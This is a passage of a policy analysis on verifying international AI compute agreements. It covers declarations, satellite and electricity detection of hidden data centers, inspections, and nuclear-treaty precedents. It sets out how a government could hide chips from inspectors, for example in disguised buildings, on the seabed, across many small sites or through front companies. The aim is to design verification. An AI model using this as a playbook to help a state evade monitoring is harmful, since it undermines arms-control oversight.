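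Sealed records also lose their value faster for chips than for warheads. A warhead can last for decades, so catching a lie after ten years is still useful. Where computing power is growing fast, the chips in a three-year-old record would provide only a small share of the current total. Opening a record after ten years would mostly expose lies about chips that had already been scrapped.

An agreement on compute should therefore set opening dates when the parties seal the record, and those dates should fall within a year or two. This is easier to accept because chip counts age quickly, and an old count becomes a poorer guide to a military's present strength each year. Site lists stay sensitive for longer because a data center remains in place for many years. Country A could open its old chip counts fairly safely, but its old site list would reveal buildings it still uses.

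## Can undeclared compute be found?

A sealed record can prove that a government left out a site, but only after somebody has found the site. Researchers disagree about how likely hidden sites are to be found. If foreign governments can find hidden data centers from outside, a total or a site list may be enough, because a government that cheated would expect to be caught. If they can't, the only way to show that a declaration is complete is to track chips from the factory.

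*How to Catch a GPU* divides enforcing an AI agreement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, ensuring that new chips go only to monitored sites, and finding chips already hidden. It concludes that as the amount of compute that matters shrinks, finding hidden chips would become impossible before the other two tasks. Inspectors can follow a known chip as well in a small site as in a large one, but a small hidden site is harder to tell from an ordinary building, and there are far more buildings of that size to search.

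### What a data center looks like from above

Satellite images can't show the chips inside a building, so analysts look at the equipment around it. Epoch AI recognizes AI data centers by their cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, cooling towers appear as blocks of large round fans, and backup generators as rows of narrow rectangles beside the main hall. A building of similar size surrounded only by trucks is probably a warehouse.

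The Federation concentrated on data centers of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy existing buildings and have no distinctive appearance. Each of Country A's government sites draws about 5 megawatts. A site of that size might well use air-cooled chillers, boxy units whose fans are clearly visible only in images with a resolution better than 30 centimeters.

Commercial images cost from about 15 dollars to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, so photographing a country of a million square kilometers once would cost at least 15 million dollars. A large government could easily afford that, but would find it much harder to decide which buildings to examine more closely.

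Public searches usually start with documents. Epoch's researchers learn of sites from news, rumors and existing databases, and often find the exact address in a building permit. They then follow the construction in satellite images. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that some sites will be too obscure to appear in any of these sources, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of compute. A military site may leave no public paperwork.

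On 4 August 2026, Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites in North America, Europe and Asia. According to Epoch data cited in *How to Catch a GPU*, the sites Epoch had identified held 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million AI chips. Epoch was looking only for large sites, so a wider search would find more, but public sources are still far from a complete map.

Satellite images are more useful for checking claims about known sites. The Federation of American Scientists compared company announcements with satellite images of data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Memphis, and found that the announcements did not always match the images. A rival with Country A's site list could check its construction dates the same way.

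### Why 10 megawatts matters

*How to Catch a GPU* puts the lower limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Below that size, a data center's cooling equipment starts to look like what other buildings use.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very: the building needs only about 2,000 square meters, and 3 percent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower |
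| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or beside the building | Not very: hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use them too |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A few outdoor air-conditioning units next to a 12-meter container | Not at all: 43 percent of US commercial buildings have similar units |

Country A's sites fall between the first two rows. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, so the navy could build a 5-megawatt site without them.

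The 10-megawatt limit also rests on a test by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognize data centers from the air. It found every site above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. His sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the range that includes Country A's. Four misses are also weak evidence that the program can't find small sites, because a program that could find half of them would still miss four in a row about one time in 16.

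*How to Catch a GPU* acknowledges that its 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public analysis. Clymer's test shows that satellites can find sites above that size, but it doesn't rule out finding smaller ones. The limit might be lower with more effort, or with the better images and other sources that intelligence agencies have. The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site, so it is too optimistic about finding a rival military's sites.

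Electricity records are also more useful for finding large data centers than small ones. AI data centers draw power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts. That estimate is probably too low, but the number is small enough that investigators could look into each one. But 10,000 to 30,000 data centers draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and at that level millions of customers have similar loads. Cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power. The US government has identified 137 of them, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 megawatts.

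Foreign investigators would also need the electricity company's cooperation, which a government hiding compute is unlikely to allow. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. A large naval base could probably draw that much power without attracting much attention.

### When a government hides a site on purpose

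*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government is actively concealing them, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. It uses production figures to put a rough upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster. Analysts would be unable to trace perhaps a million chips, so the largest hidden cluster could not be much bigger than that. The bound is little help with Country A, whose 10,000 missing chips are one percent of it.

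A government could disguise a data center as an ordinary industrial building, or put it underground or on the seabed. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined the seabed option for a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. They judged it possible for a rich state but much harder than hiding a site on land. Few ships and shipyards can do the work, so other governments can watch them. Large clusters also need constant repairs, which are very difficult underwater.

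Deliveries and staff attract much less notice on land. Teague and colleagues, who compare these options only briefly, expect a disguised industrial building to be the easiest kind of site to hide during construction, though perhaps easier to detect than an underwater one once it is running. Country A needs to hide only 5,000 chips, or 625 servers, at each site. These could fit in a building the navy already has, so there might be no construction to see.

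Repairs make a hidden site harder to keep secret. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 5,000 would have two or three interruptions a day. Country A would need technicians at or near both hidden sites, and each technician would know about the chips.

Agreements can also restrict concealment. US and Soviet (later Russian) treaties from 1972 onward barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites and similar monitoring. A compute agreement could include the same rule, but it would be hard to apply to a data center inside an ordinary-looking building, because a roof and walls are not evidence of deliberate concealment.

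### Twenty small sites training one model

A single hidden site of 5,000 chips could worry a rival more if it could help train a large AI model together with other sites. In late 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argued that training large models was becoming less dependent on huge data centers. It gave the example of 100,000 H100s split among 20 data centers of 5,000 each, all training one model together.

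Distributed training spreads the work over several sites connected by slower links than those inside a single data center. In one method, each site trains its own copy of the model on different data, and the sites combine their results only occasionally, which greatly reduces the traffic between them. Google trained its largest Gemini model across several data centers, although these were connected by Google's own powerful network.

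*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that a state might split a training run among 20 sites even if this made the run 30 percent more expensive. The 30 percent is an illustration, and the paper calls its own reading of the research cursory. Its evidence stops in 2024 and comes mostly from small experiments, so it doesn't establish how well 20 secret sites would work together today. Decentralized training remains a concern in Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which gives it as an example of research that governments might ban because it would endanger verification.

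Using many small sites also gives rivals more chances to find one. The table shows the chance that they find at least one, assuming that finding one site doesn't change the chance of finding another.

| Chance of finding any one site | Chance of finding at least one of 2 sites | Chance of finding at least one of 20 sites |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 10 percent | 64 percent |
| 10 percent | 19 percent | 88 percent |
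| 20 percent | 36 percent | 99 percent |

A government that wanted to hide 100,000 chips in this way would probably be caught even if each site were well hidden. Country A, with only two sites, would have a good chance of keeping both secret. Both conclusions depend heavily on the assumption that sites are detected independently. If satellites can't distinguish a 5-megawatt data center from a factory, they will miss all 20 sites, and if one contractor built all 20, a single employee could expose them all.

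Small sites will also become more powerful. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, chips' computing power per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a cluster that provides 5,000 H100-equivalents on 5 megawatts today would need only about 1.2 megawatts with chips made three years from now, which would bring it much closer in size to the sites that Clymer's program missed.

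### Intelligence, whistleblowers and purchase records

Nuclear inspectors have usually learned about secret sites from intelligence agencies. Baker looked at the four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, their tips were the main or only reason for the investigation. In Iraq, inspectors had exceptional powers from the UN Security Council after the Gulf War. Baker found no country where the IAEA's ordinary procedures had uncovered the site first.

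Baker counts only four countries, and he doesn't count individual sites. Almost all of his evidence comes from countries where the IAEA's stricter inspection rules were not in force, and it leaves out any secrets that were never discovered. Tips can also come late. Western agencies told the IAEA about Syria's reactor only after Israel had bombed it. But the threat of exposure can make a government confess. Iran told the IAEA about one of its plants shortly before Western governments announced it, reportedly after learning that Western spies had found it.

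A tip usually needs follow-up. When the IAEA asked Syria about some suspicious material, Syria said it was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as filtering acid. If Country A claimed that a suspected data center belonged to a company, purchase records could test the claim in the same way. They would be less useful for discovering a site, because they can't reveal a gap of 10,000 chips when the estimate for the whole country is off by much more than that.

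AI projects may be harder for spies to find than weapons programs were. Scher, writing about secret research, points out that data centers and chips are the only parts of AI research with a notable physical footprint, and that the research needs relatively few chips. Some of it can run on fewer than eight H100s. But ten thousand chips leave more traces, including deliveries, electricity use and staff.

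*Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence as three separate ways to check a declaration, but calls their effectiveness unclear. It describes satellite images as a less robust supplement. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If 60 people know about Country A's hidden sites and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting them in a given year, there is a 45 percent chance that at least one will. If each has a 0.1 percent chance, the total falls to 6 percent. Nobody knows which individual chance is closer for a military unit whose members might go to prison for talking.

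Scher suggests paying whistleblowers and offering asylum to their families. He bases the payments on a US program for reporting financial fraud, which gives informants a share of the money regulators collect and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. Exposing a secret navy data center would produce no fine to share, so the governments in the agreement would have to set aside money for rewards.

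Inspectors could also ask to interview staff, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows at the facilities its inspectors visit. The convention also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, which that member cannot refuse, but no member has ever done so. A compute agreement would need a similar power to follow up tips, and governments would have to be willing to use it.

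### How Country B could expose the two hidden sites

Suppose a technician tells Country B that Country A's navy is running 5,000 H100s in a building that Country A's declaration leaves out. What Country B can do with the tip depends on how detailed the declaration is.

| Country A's declaration | What Country B must find to prove that something is missing |
|---|---|
| National total of 90,000 | At least 19 of the 20 government sites, with a chip count at each |
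| List of 18 sites | One unlisted site, and evidence that the government owns or reserves its chips |
| Serial record written by Country A | One unlisted chip that the government owns or reserves |
| Serial record compared with factory records | Nothing further, if the factories recorded the chips as sold to the government |

With only a total, Country B can't tell whether the 90,000 chips include these 5,000, and the technician may not know either. To prove the total false, Country B would have to find more than 90,000 government chips, which would take 19 sites of 5,000 chips each. A total is therefore enough only if outsiders can find nearly every government site and count its chips without the government's help. No source discussed here suggests that they can.

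With a site list, finding one unlisted state data center is enough to show a violation. But a satellite search without a tip would turn up many candidates. If the companies in Country A also kept their 900,000 chips in clusters of 5,000, they would have 180 sites much like the navy's. A perfect search would then find 200 data centers, 18 of them on the list, and only two of the other 182 would be violations.

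A serial record that a country writes itself doesn't make its hidden sites easier to find. Factory records could show, without a search, that chips are missing from the country's record, except for chips that a ministry bought through a front company or before tracking began.

*How to Catch a GPU* argues that if every new chip were tracked, governments would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. For Country A, verification would then depend on how well rivals can find its 10,000 old H100s. Time helps the search in one way, because the old H100s will still draw about 5 megawatts at each site, while the newer chips that need less power for the same computing will be tracked.

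In another respect, old chips become more dangerous over time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that better methods reduce the compute needed to train a model of a given ability about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. Old chips will make up a shrinking share of the world's compute, so they matter less to a rival comparing military strength. But they could still train models that were out of reach when Country A hid them, which matters more if the agreement is meant to prevent anyone from building a particular kind of AI.

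### A test with known small sites

A blind trial would be the best way to resolve the disagreement about satellites. Cloud companies and governments could volunteer data centers of 1, 3, 5 and 8 megawatts, and the organizers would mix them with hospitals, factories, cold stores and cryptocurrency mines on an unlabeled map. Searchers would then have to say which buildings held AI chips. Including many sites between 3 and 10 megawatts would fill the gap in Clymer's test.

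The trial would need more than four small sites. If the searchers found all 30 sites of a given size, the organizers could be about 95 percent confident that the method finds at least nine in ten similar sites. False alarms matter as much as misses. If a country has 100,000 buildings big enough to hold 5,000 chips and the searchers wrongly flag one percent of them, they will have about 1,000 false leads to investigate.

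In a second round, the volunteers should try to hide their sites, since *How to Catch a GPU* calls concealment under-investigated and its effects highly uncertain. A third round could give the searchers electricity data and purchase records as well as images, to test whether combining sources lets them find smaller sites. Intelligence agencies may not want to publish their results, but a government could run the same trial in secret before deciding which level of detail to demand in declarations.

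On the evidence so far, searchers can reliably find only undeclared sites much larger than 5 megawatts, so a government that cares about 10,000 missing chips should insist on factory records as well as a site list. If searchers could find most disguised 5-megawatt sites without too many false alarms, a site list with rights to visit suspicious buildings would probably be enough for state compute. The trial couldn't measure how often technicians or spies would reveal hidden sites, so negotiators would still have to guess, even though human sources have exposed most secret nuclear programs.

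## What each level gives away and how intrusive its checks are

A government that asks its rival for site lists and factory records will have to hand over its own. Its armed forces will want to know whether the added assurance is worth revealing those secrets, and researchers tend toward different answers.

A state has to reveal enough to show that it is keeping an agreement, but an enemy may be able to use what it reveals. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff. It is worst when the information is sensitive, when inspectors learn a lot that has nothing to do with the agreement, and when spies could not have found out the information anyway. They expect that armed forces that see AI chips as crucial to their power will not want a rival to know where all their chips are. Baker is less worried about revealing locations. Nearly every country has told international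 inspectors where its nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

Suppose Country A honestly declares all 100,000 of its chips at all 20 sites. What Country B's intelligence analysts could learn depends on which document they get.

### Strength, growth and blind spots

If Country A declares a total of 100,000 H100-equivalents, Country B, which holds 120,000, learns that it is ahead. Its analysts can also work out the largest job Country A could attempt. Running at half their rated 8-bit speed, 100,000 H100s would perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days, ten times as many as in the training run that Shavit's inspectors would look for. This is only an upper limit, because the analysts would not know whether fast links join the chips.

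Regular updates show the pace of a buildup. If Country A's total rises from 100,000 to 105,000 in one quarter and to 130,000 in the next, a new expansion has started, and Country B can look for about 25 megawatts of new computing.

A total also lets a rival work out how much its spies have missed. If Country A declares 100,000 chips and Country B has already found 85,000 of them at 17 sites, Country B learns that 15,000 more exist, which is about three sites of the usual size. If it had found all 20 sites, it would know it could stop searching.

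These losses are modest for a strong state. The National Academies thought the United States could declare its nuclear stockpile without any security risk because the stockpile was so large, although it would lose bargaining leverage if Russia did not reciprocate. A weak state has more to lose because, as Harack and colleagues point out, verification can expose a government that has been bluffing about its power.

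### Addresses

Governments attacked data centers with drones and missiles in 2026. On 1 March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged another in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the facilities went offline and that banking and payments suffered. By August, Iran and the United States had hit at least five data centers in the region between them, according to WTOP News' *Los centros de datos de IA se han convertido en blancos fáciles* (2026). Iran's Revolutionary Guards had published a list of 29 technology targets. After a second strike in Bahrain in July, Iran said it chose the site because Amazon provides cloud services for US military intelligence.

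Nobody needed a compute declaration to plan these attacks, which supports the view that a site list reveals little, at least about cloud companies' large data centers, which are fairly easy to find. A 5-megawatt server hall on a naval base is harder to find. Listing a site that Country B has already found does Country A no harm and gives Country B little new information. If Country B could never have found the site, listing it gives away a target but also provides the most assurance. Site lists therefore tend to provide more assurance when they give away more secrets, and a military can't provide that assurance while keeping those secrets.

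Declaring warheads could help an enemy choose targets, but the National Academies replied that the United States and Russia had probably already identified each other's nuclear facilities. Both countries also had missiles on submarines that would survive a first strike. Neither point applies to AI chips, because analysts probably don't know where most small clusters are, and no government is known to keep a reserve of chips at sea to survive an attack.

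The damage also depends on how a government spreads its chips across sites. Country A would lose 5 percent of its compute if an enemy destroyed any one of its sites. Country B has half its compute at one site of 60,000 H100-equivalents, so it would give away far more by publishing that site's address.

Even in peacetime, an address helps someone plan a cyberattack or cut a power line. The operator's name shows which agencies have AI programs. If four of Country A's sites belong to the signals intelligence service and none to the army, Country B learns something about Country A's priorities that satellite images could not show.

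The list would also link companies to the military, because chips that a ministry has reserved in a commercial data center count as state compute and a complete list would name the building. In Herald Business' *Nvidia, Amazon among US tech firms targeted*, Andrew Reddie, a professor at Berkeley, says that from Iran's perspective an Amazon data center is in effect a US military installation. A cloud company might refuse government contracts if signing one put its building on a list given to that government's enemies.

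A saboteur would gain more from a floor plan and a description of the power supply than from a chip count. Country A could give the address and chip count in its site list and keep the floor plan at the site for inspectors to read when they arrive.

### Suppliers, smugglers and movements

A serial record adds the history of each chip. The manufacturer usually knows who first bought it, so if the manufacturer is in Country B, analysts there could trace the chips back through Country A's suppliers.

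This matters most to a government that has obtained chips despite export controls. Suppose smugglers supplied 15,000 of Country A's chips. An honest serial record would help Country B find the resellers, prosecute them and close the route, so Country A might prefer to leave those chips out. Asking for serial numbers could therefore produce a less complete declaration than asking for a total, at least from the states with the most smuggled chips.

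Negotiators could offer an amnesty for chips bought before the baseline, but Country B would still learn the routes. Inspectors could instead give each old chip a new number unrelated to the manufacturer's. That would hide the supplier, but it would also prevent anyone from comparing the record with factory lists, which is the main reason to want serial records.

The types and numbers of chips at a site also hint at its purpose. Chips that are best at running finished models suggest a service in daily use, while thousands of training chips suggest that the agency is building its own models. Replacement rates can also show how a site is run. If Site 7 replaces 80 chips a year when 22 or 23 would be normal, the navy is probably running its chips hard or cooling them poorly.

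Movements may be the most sensitive part of the record. If it shows 600 chips going to an air base in the same week as a troop buildup, Country B has a warning. Nuclear treaties had a similar problem, and Baker notes that START I let either side suspend almost all verification while it dispersed its nuclear forces, provided it did so rarely and in a crisis. A chip agreement could copy this rule, but suspending verification would itself alert the rival. Reporting movements a few months late, as in Moon's warhead passports, would protect operations better, though inspectors would have an out-of-date record.

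If a government bought its chips openly and has already listed its sites, a serial record gives away less than its length suggests, because Country B would already have the addresses and chip counts. Those matter more in a war than serial numbers do.

### What inspectors see

Inspectors checking a declaration may see more than the government chose to declare. To count 5,000 chips at Site 7, they have to walk through server rooms in a naval research center. They could see how many people work there, whose names are on the doors and what stands in the next building. According to Harack and colleagues, Saddam Hussein kept obstructing UN weapons inspectors partly because he feared that they would expose his security services and that foreign powers would use the information to attack his regime.

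Serial records can shorten an inspection, because inspectors can check a few dozen randomly chosen chips instead of counting every server. But they don't reduce the number of rooms inspectors need to enter if they are also looking for unlisted chips.

Visits also disrupt work. Baker quotes the chief US negotiator of New START, who heard "loud and clear" from the military about the interruptions inspections caused. The National Academies' plan for inspecting stored warheads would stop all movement in the storage area until the inspectors finished. A similar freeze at Site 7 might last a day.

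### A database worth stealing

At 100 characters per chip, a declaration of 100,000 chips would take up about 10 megabytes, and a record of all 20 million of the world's AI chips would fit on a memory card. If an international body kept several rivals' records together, a spy who broke in once would get all of them, including a spy working for a government that had never joined the agreement.

The IAEA's record is the best evidence that such a body can keep secrets. Baker cites an IAEA report that found no substantiated case of unauthorized disclosure since 1970, and no complaint of one from any inspected government. That is a good record, but it is the agency's own account, and skilled theft would have gone unnoticed. Most IAEA records also concern civilian nuclear material, which fewer governments would want to bomb than a rival's military computers.

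Shavit's directory would be an even better target because it would link every chip to its owner from the day it left the factory. Rivals need factory records to find missing chips, so the check that best shows whether a declaration is complete also creates the most dangerous database. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns more broadly that verification without restraint could centralize information and power. It proposes safeguards such as limiting oversight to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

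More detailed declarations also require more record-keeping. The National Academies expected regular exchanges to add little work because governments presumably already keep databases of their warheads. But a ministry that has never tracked its chips individually would have to create such records.

| Level | What the data reveal | What inspectors see on site | Burden and risk of the database |
|---|---|---|---|
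| National total | Relative strength, pace of growth, how much a rival's spies have missed | Nothing, because there is no address to visit | A few figures a year; a thief gains almost nothing |
| Site list | Targets, agencies with AI programs, companies that serve the military | Every server room and storeroom, plus whatever is nearby | 20 entries for Country A; a stolen list stays useful for years because buildings don't move |
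| Serial record | All of that, plus suppliers, smuggled chips, repairs and movements | A few dozen chosen chips, or every room if inspectors also search for extra ones | 100,000 entries with constant updates; a thief gains the full history |

### Ways to give away less

Governments can exchange declarations in confidence. The National Academies thought this would achieve most of the security benefits while keeping the locations of warheads from terrorists and protesters. It would not protect sites from the rival that receives the list. In the Gulf, though, the attacker was a third country, Iran, and a confidential exchange between Washington and Beijing would keep a site list from it unless someone leaked the list. Negotiators could easily overlook that a technician who has never seen a secret list can't know that her building is missing from it. A government could reduce this problem by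 telling staff at each declared site that the site is on the list.

Rounding hides small purchases. If both governments round to the nearest 25,000, Country A's honest total of 100,000 and its false total of 90,000 both come out as 100,000. Outsiders estimating the whole national stock could not have detected a gap of 10,000 anyway, so rounding a total does little to weaken verification. Rounding the count at a site would be a mistake, because the inspector needs an exact number to check.

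Of the measures that require no new technology, a minimum site size seems to offer the best tradeoff, because it protects more secrets for each chip left out. With a minimum of 1,000 H100-equivalents, Country B could keep its 180 smallest sites secret, which hold only 8 percent of its compute. Many of these sites are probably at working bases, where revealing an address would be most sensitive.

Inspectors can also do their job when some equipment is hidden from them. Under START I, they counted a missile's warheads without seeing them. The host removed the missile's nose cover and covered the warheads, either separately or with one hard cover that had a hollow for each, and the inspectors counted the shapes. This worked because warheads take up space, so a cover of the right size can't hide a second warhead. Covers work less well for servers, because an empty server case looks the same as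 a full one. Country A could cover screens, cables and door signs, but inspectors would still have to open some servers.

Power measurements could replace some of that access. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so a meter on a covered server could show that it wasn't empty. The host would have to run an agreed test program during the measurement, because readings from a normal day might reveal something about the navy's work.

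Limiting inspectors to counting would protect the most sensitive information, including models, data and the purpose of the work. Baker lists precautions that nuclear states already accept. The host examines the inspectors' equipment when it arrives and escorts the inspectors throughout their visit. Teams that monitor a perimeter may not enter the facility, and cameras may not send live pictures out of the country. But inspectors who only count racks in the rooms they are shown can't find a hidden room or a fast cable to another site.

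START I also capped visits to check the warheads on missiles at ten a year, with no more than two at any base. If inspectors visited ten different sites a year, chosen at random from Country A's 18 declared sites, each site would have a 56 percent chance of a visit that year. A cap limits how much inspectors see, but it also gives a cheating site a fair chance of going a year without a visit.

Sealed records protect best against theft, because a database of salted hashes is useless to someone who steals it. They only delay disclosure to the rival, who learns the contents of each entry when it is opened. The National Academies suggest adding large numbers of dummy entries if a state wants to hide its total as well. That would usually be unnecessary for compute, where the total is the least sensitive figure.

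### Checking what chips do without seeing the work

Some researchers want to go beyond counting and verify how chips are used. Naci Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. His design is meant for rival states that don't trust each other's hardware. According to Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, it would work roughly like this:

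1. Devices on the network cables record the data that passes between the chips.
2. The operator keeps the recordings and gives the other government only hashes of them.
3. The other government picks some recordings at random.
4. The operator loads those into an isolated computer, which checks them and releases only an answer in a form both sides agreed on beforehand.

No confidential data would leave the building, even encrypted. Cankaya argues that totals such as the share of compute used for training are too coarse to reveal forbidden work, so a system must be able to identify each job.

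The design would depend on continuous monitoring of who enters the data center and which devices they touch, with cameras, sensors or guards from different countries, which is far more intrusive than a count. A navy that won't admit inspectors for a day is unlikely to accept permanent guards. The system is also only a proposal. Cankaya calls his paper a working draft and its section on possible attacks underdeveloped, and he admits that technical faults could look like cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also cautions that many such technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested.

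A state that has promised only to declare its chips doesn't need any of this, because it has made no promise about their use. But part of the idea would help with factory records. Country A could load its serial record into an isolated computer, and the manufacturers could load their sales lists. The computer could release only the serial numbers that failed to match, so Country B would learn nothing about the chips that matched. This is much simpler than analyzing AI work, but the two governments would still have to agree on the computer and guard it.

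### Whether military sites should be exempt

Many officials would probably say that no protection is good enough for some buildings. At a codebreaking center, the number of chips may itself be a secret, and a single visit could put staff at risk. Exempting the most secret sites may also be the only way to win the consent of a defense ministry that can veto the agreement, and rivals would still learn about the rest.

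Opponents reply that a government that wants to cheat could put its chips at the exempt sites. If 12 of Country A's 20 sites are military, exempting them hides 60,000 of its 100,000 chips, and the government could move the other 40,000 onto a base. It would not need to move them far. Baker recounts that Iraq ran its secret nuclear program in buildings next to ones that inspectors were visiting.

The opponents have the better argument where the agreement covers state compute, because an unlimited exemption would leave almost nothing to declare. A capped exemption is easier to defend. Each government could keep, for example, 10,000 chips at secret addresses, as long as it included them in its total. But the cap can be verified only if someone can check that total. With factory records, Country B could see that manufacturers had sold 100,000 chips to Country A's government, subtract the 90,000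 that inspectors could visit, and confirm that no more than 10,000 were at secret addresses. Without those records, Country B could not tell whether the secret sites held 10,000 chips or 50,000.

Governments could also avoid much of the dispute by choosing where to build AI data centers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, recommends against putting them inside sensitive military facilities, because this could make verification much more difficult. A host with missiles or intelligence files in the same compound has a legitimate reason to turn inspectors away, and outsiders can't tell whether the host is using it as an excuse. Harack and colleagues also advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible.

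Military planners could object that a data center outside the fence loses the base's guards and air defenses, and that the Gulf attacks make this a bad time to give them up. Classified work also needs secure buildings and networks, which bases already have. Moving existing equipment is another obstacle. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* asks countries not to house AI chips with unrelated computers, but concedes that separating them could be more trouble than monitoring a mixed site. So the advice is most useful for clusters that governments haven't built yet. A defense ministry still choosing a site could put the cluster in its own fenced compound, a few kilometers from anything else it wants to hide.

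### A mock inspection at a classified site

Governments could test much of this without a treaty. A defense ministry would choose one of its own classified data centers and ask intelligence officers from an allied country to act as inspectors. Before some visits, the organizers would secretly remove 500 of the site's 5,000 chips, and before others they would hide 500 extra chips in a storeroom. The inspectors would get more access each time, first only counting covered racks, then also being allowed to search every room, and finally having full access to cables and staff.

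After each visit, the officers would write down everything they learned, and the site's security staff would compare their notes with a list of secrets drawn up beforehand. The ministry would then know how often each set of rules exposed the cheating and which secrets it revealed. It could also test the documents by giving analysts first only a total, then a site list, then a serial record, and asking what they could infer.

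According to the National Academies, US and Russian weapons laboratories worked together in the 1990s on ways to monitor warheads without revealing their design. For AI, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists pilot programs and attacks by friendly testers among the next steps. Allied officers testing the checks would probably notice less than a hostile intelligence service with years to prepare, so finding no leak would be weaker evidence that the checks protect secrets than finding one would be that they don't.

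If inspectors who were only allowed to count chips found the missing ones and learned nothing on the list of secrets, a ministry would have little reason to demand an exemption for similar sites. If they kept learning secrets because of what else was on the base, the ministry would have a good reason to move the chips. The case for exempting the site would hold up only if the secrets came from the chips themselves, such as their number or type.

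## Do coarse disclosures lead to fuller ones?

Even a defense ministry that refuses every inspection might agree to publish a national compute total. Supporters of moving in stages think this would lead to fuller disclosures, because officials would have to build an inventory and settle the counting rules, rivals would feel pressure to publish their own figures, and a later government could offer a little more. Critics expect the government to stop there, because it would already have credit for being open and could point to the total whenever anyone asked for a site list.

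No rival governments have exchanged figures for state AI compute, so the evidence has to come from disclosures about weapons. The cases are few and can mislead, because a government that already meant to disclose a great deal would probably publish a total first. The total may therefore not have caused the fuller disclosure that followed.

### Warhead totals

In 1994 the United States released the size of its nuclear stockpile for every year from 1945 to 1961 and the number of warheads it had retired or dismantled since 1945. It also published figures for its military plutonium and enriched uranium. According to Fetter, a major motive was to encourage the other nuclear powers to do the same. By 2003 only Britain had done so, giving a detailed account of its plutonium and promising to keep fewer than 200 warheads available for use.

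In May 2010 the United States published its stockpile figures for the missing years, including 5,113 warheads in September 2009. Britain announced a ceiling of 225 later that month, and France had already given a figure of fewer than 300 in 2008. The figures were useful in themselves because they let anyone see that the US stockpile had fallen from a peak of 31,255 in 1967.

Nuclear states later withdrew some of their disclosures. The first Trump administration stopped releasing the annual US warhead total after 2018. The Biden administration resumed in 2021 and reported 3,748 warheads in its 2024 release. Britain raised its warhead ceiling to 260 in 2021 and stopped publishing how many it kept ready. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would enlarge its arsenal and no longer reveal its size.

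Russia and China never published totals for their nuclear stockpiles. In September 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to exchange detailed information on their stockpiles, but in 1995 Russia refused to discuss a draft meant to carry out that promise. The draft called for a confidential exchange of current inventories, plus the number of warheads dismantled each year since 1980 and the fissile material produced each year since 1970. The American chairman of the working group had the impression that this "went well beyond what they were prepared to consider". In 1997 the two presidents agreed that their next treaty would cover warhead inventories, but talks stalled, mainly over missile defense. The treaty that Presidents Bush and Putin signed in 2002 had no verification provisions. China came closest to publishing a total in 2004, when its foreign ministry claimed the smallest arsenal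 of the five recognized nuclear states.

In three decades, no government that published a warhead total went on to publish a list of warheads by site. Washington and Moscow did exchange much fuller data, but they did so under treaties, and the data covered missiles and bombers. Fetter explains that negotiators concentrated on these because they are much easier to count and far harder to hide than warheads.

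### Yearly plutonium reports

Since 1997, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Japan, Germany, Belgium and Switzerland have had a voluntary arrangement to send the IAEA yearly figures for their civil plutonium, which the agency publishes. The figures are rounded national totals, broken down by the stage the material has reached, such as storage at a reprocessing plant or fuel waiting at a reactor. The arrangement gives the IAEA no right to check them.

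Most of the nine countries kept reporting, a better record than for warhead totals. Britain, France and Germany also added figures for civil highly enriched uranium, and Japan publishes its plutonium holdings for each facility. But the common reporting form hardly changed in more than 25 years.

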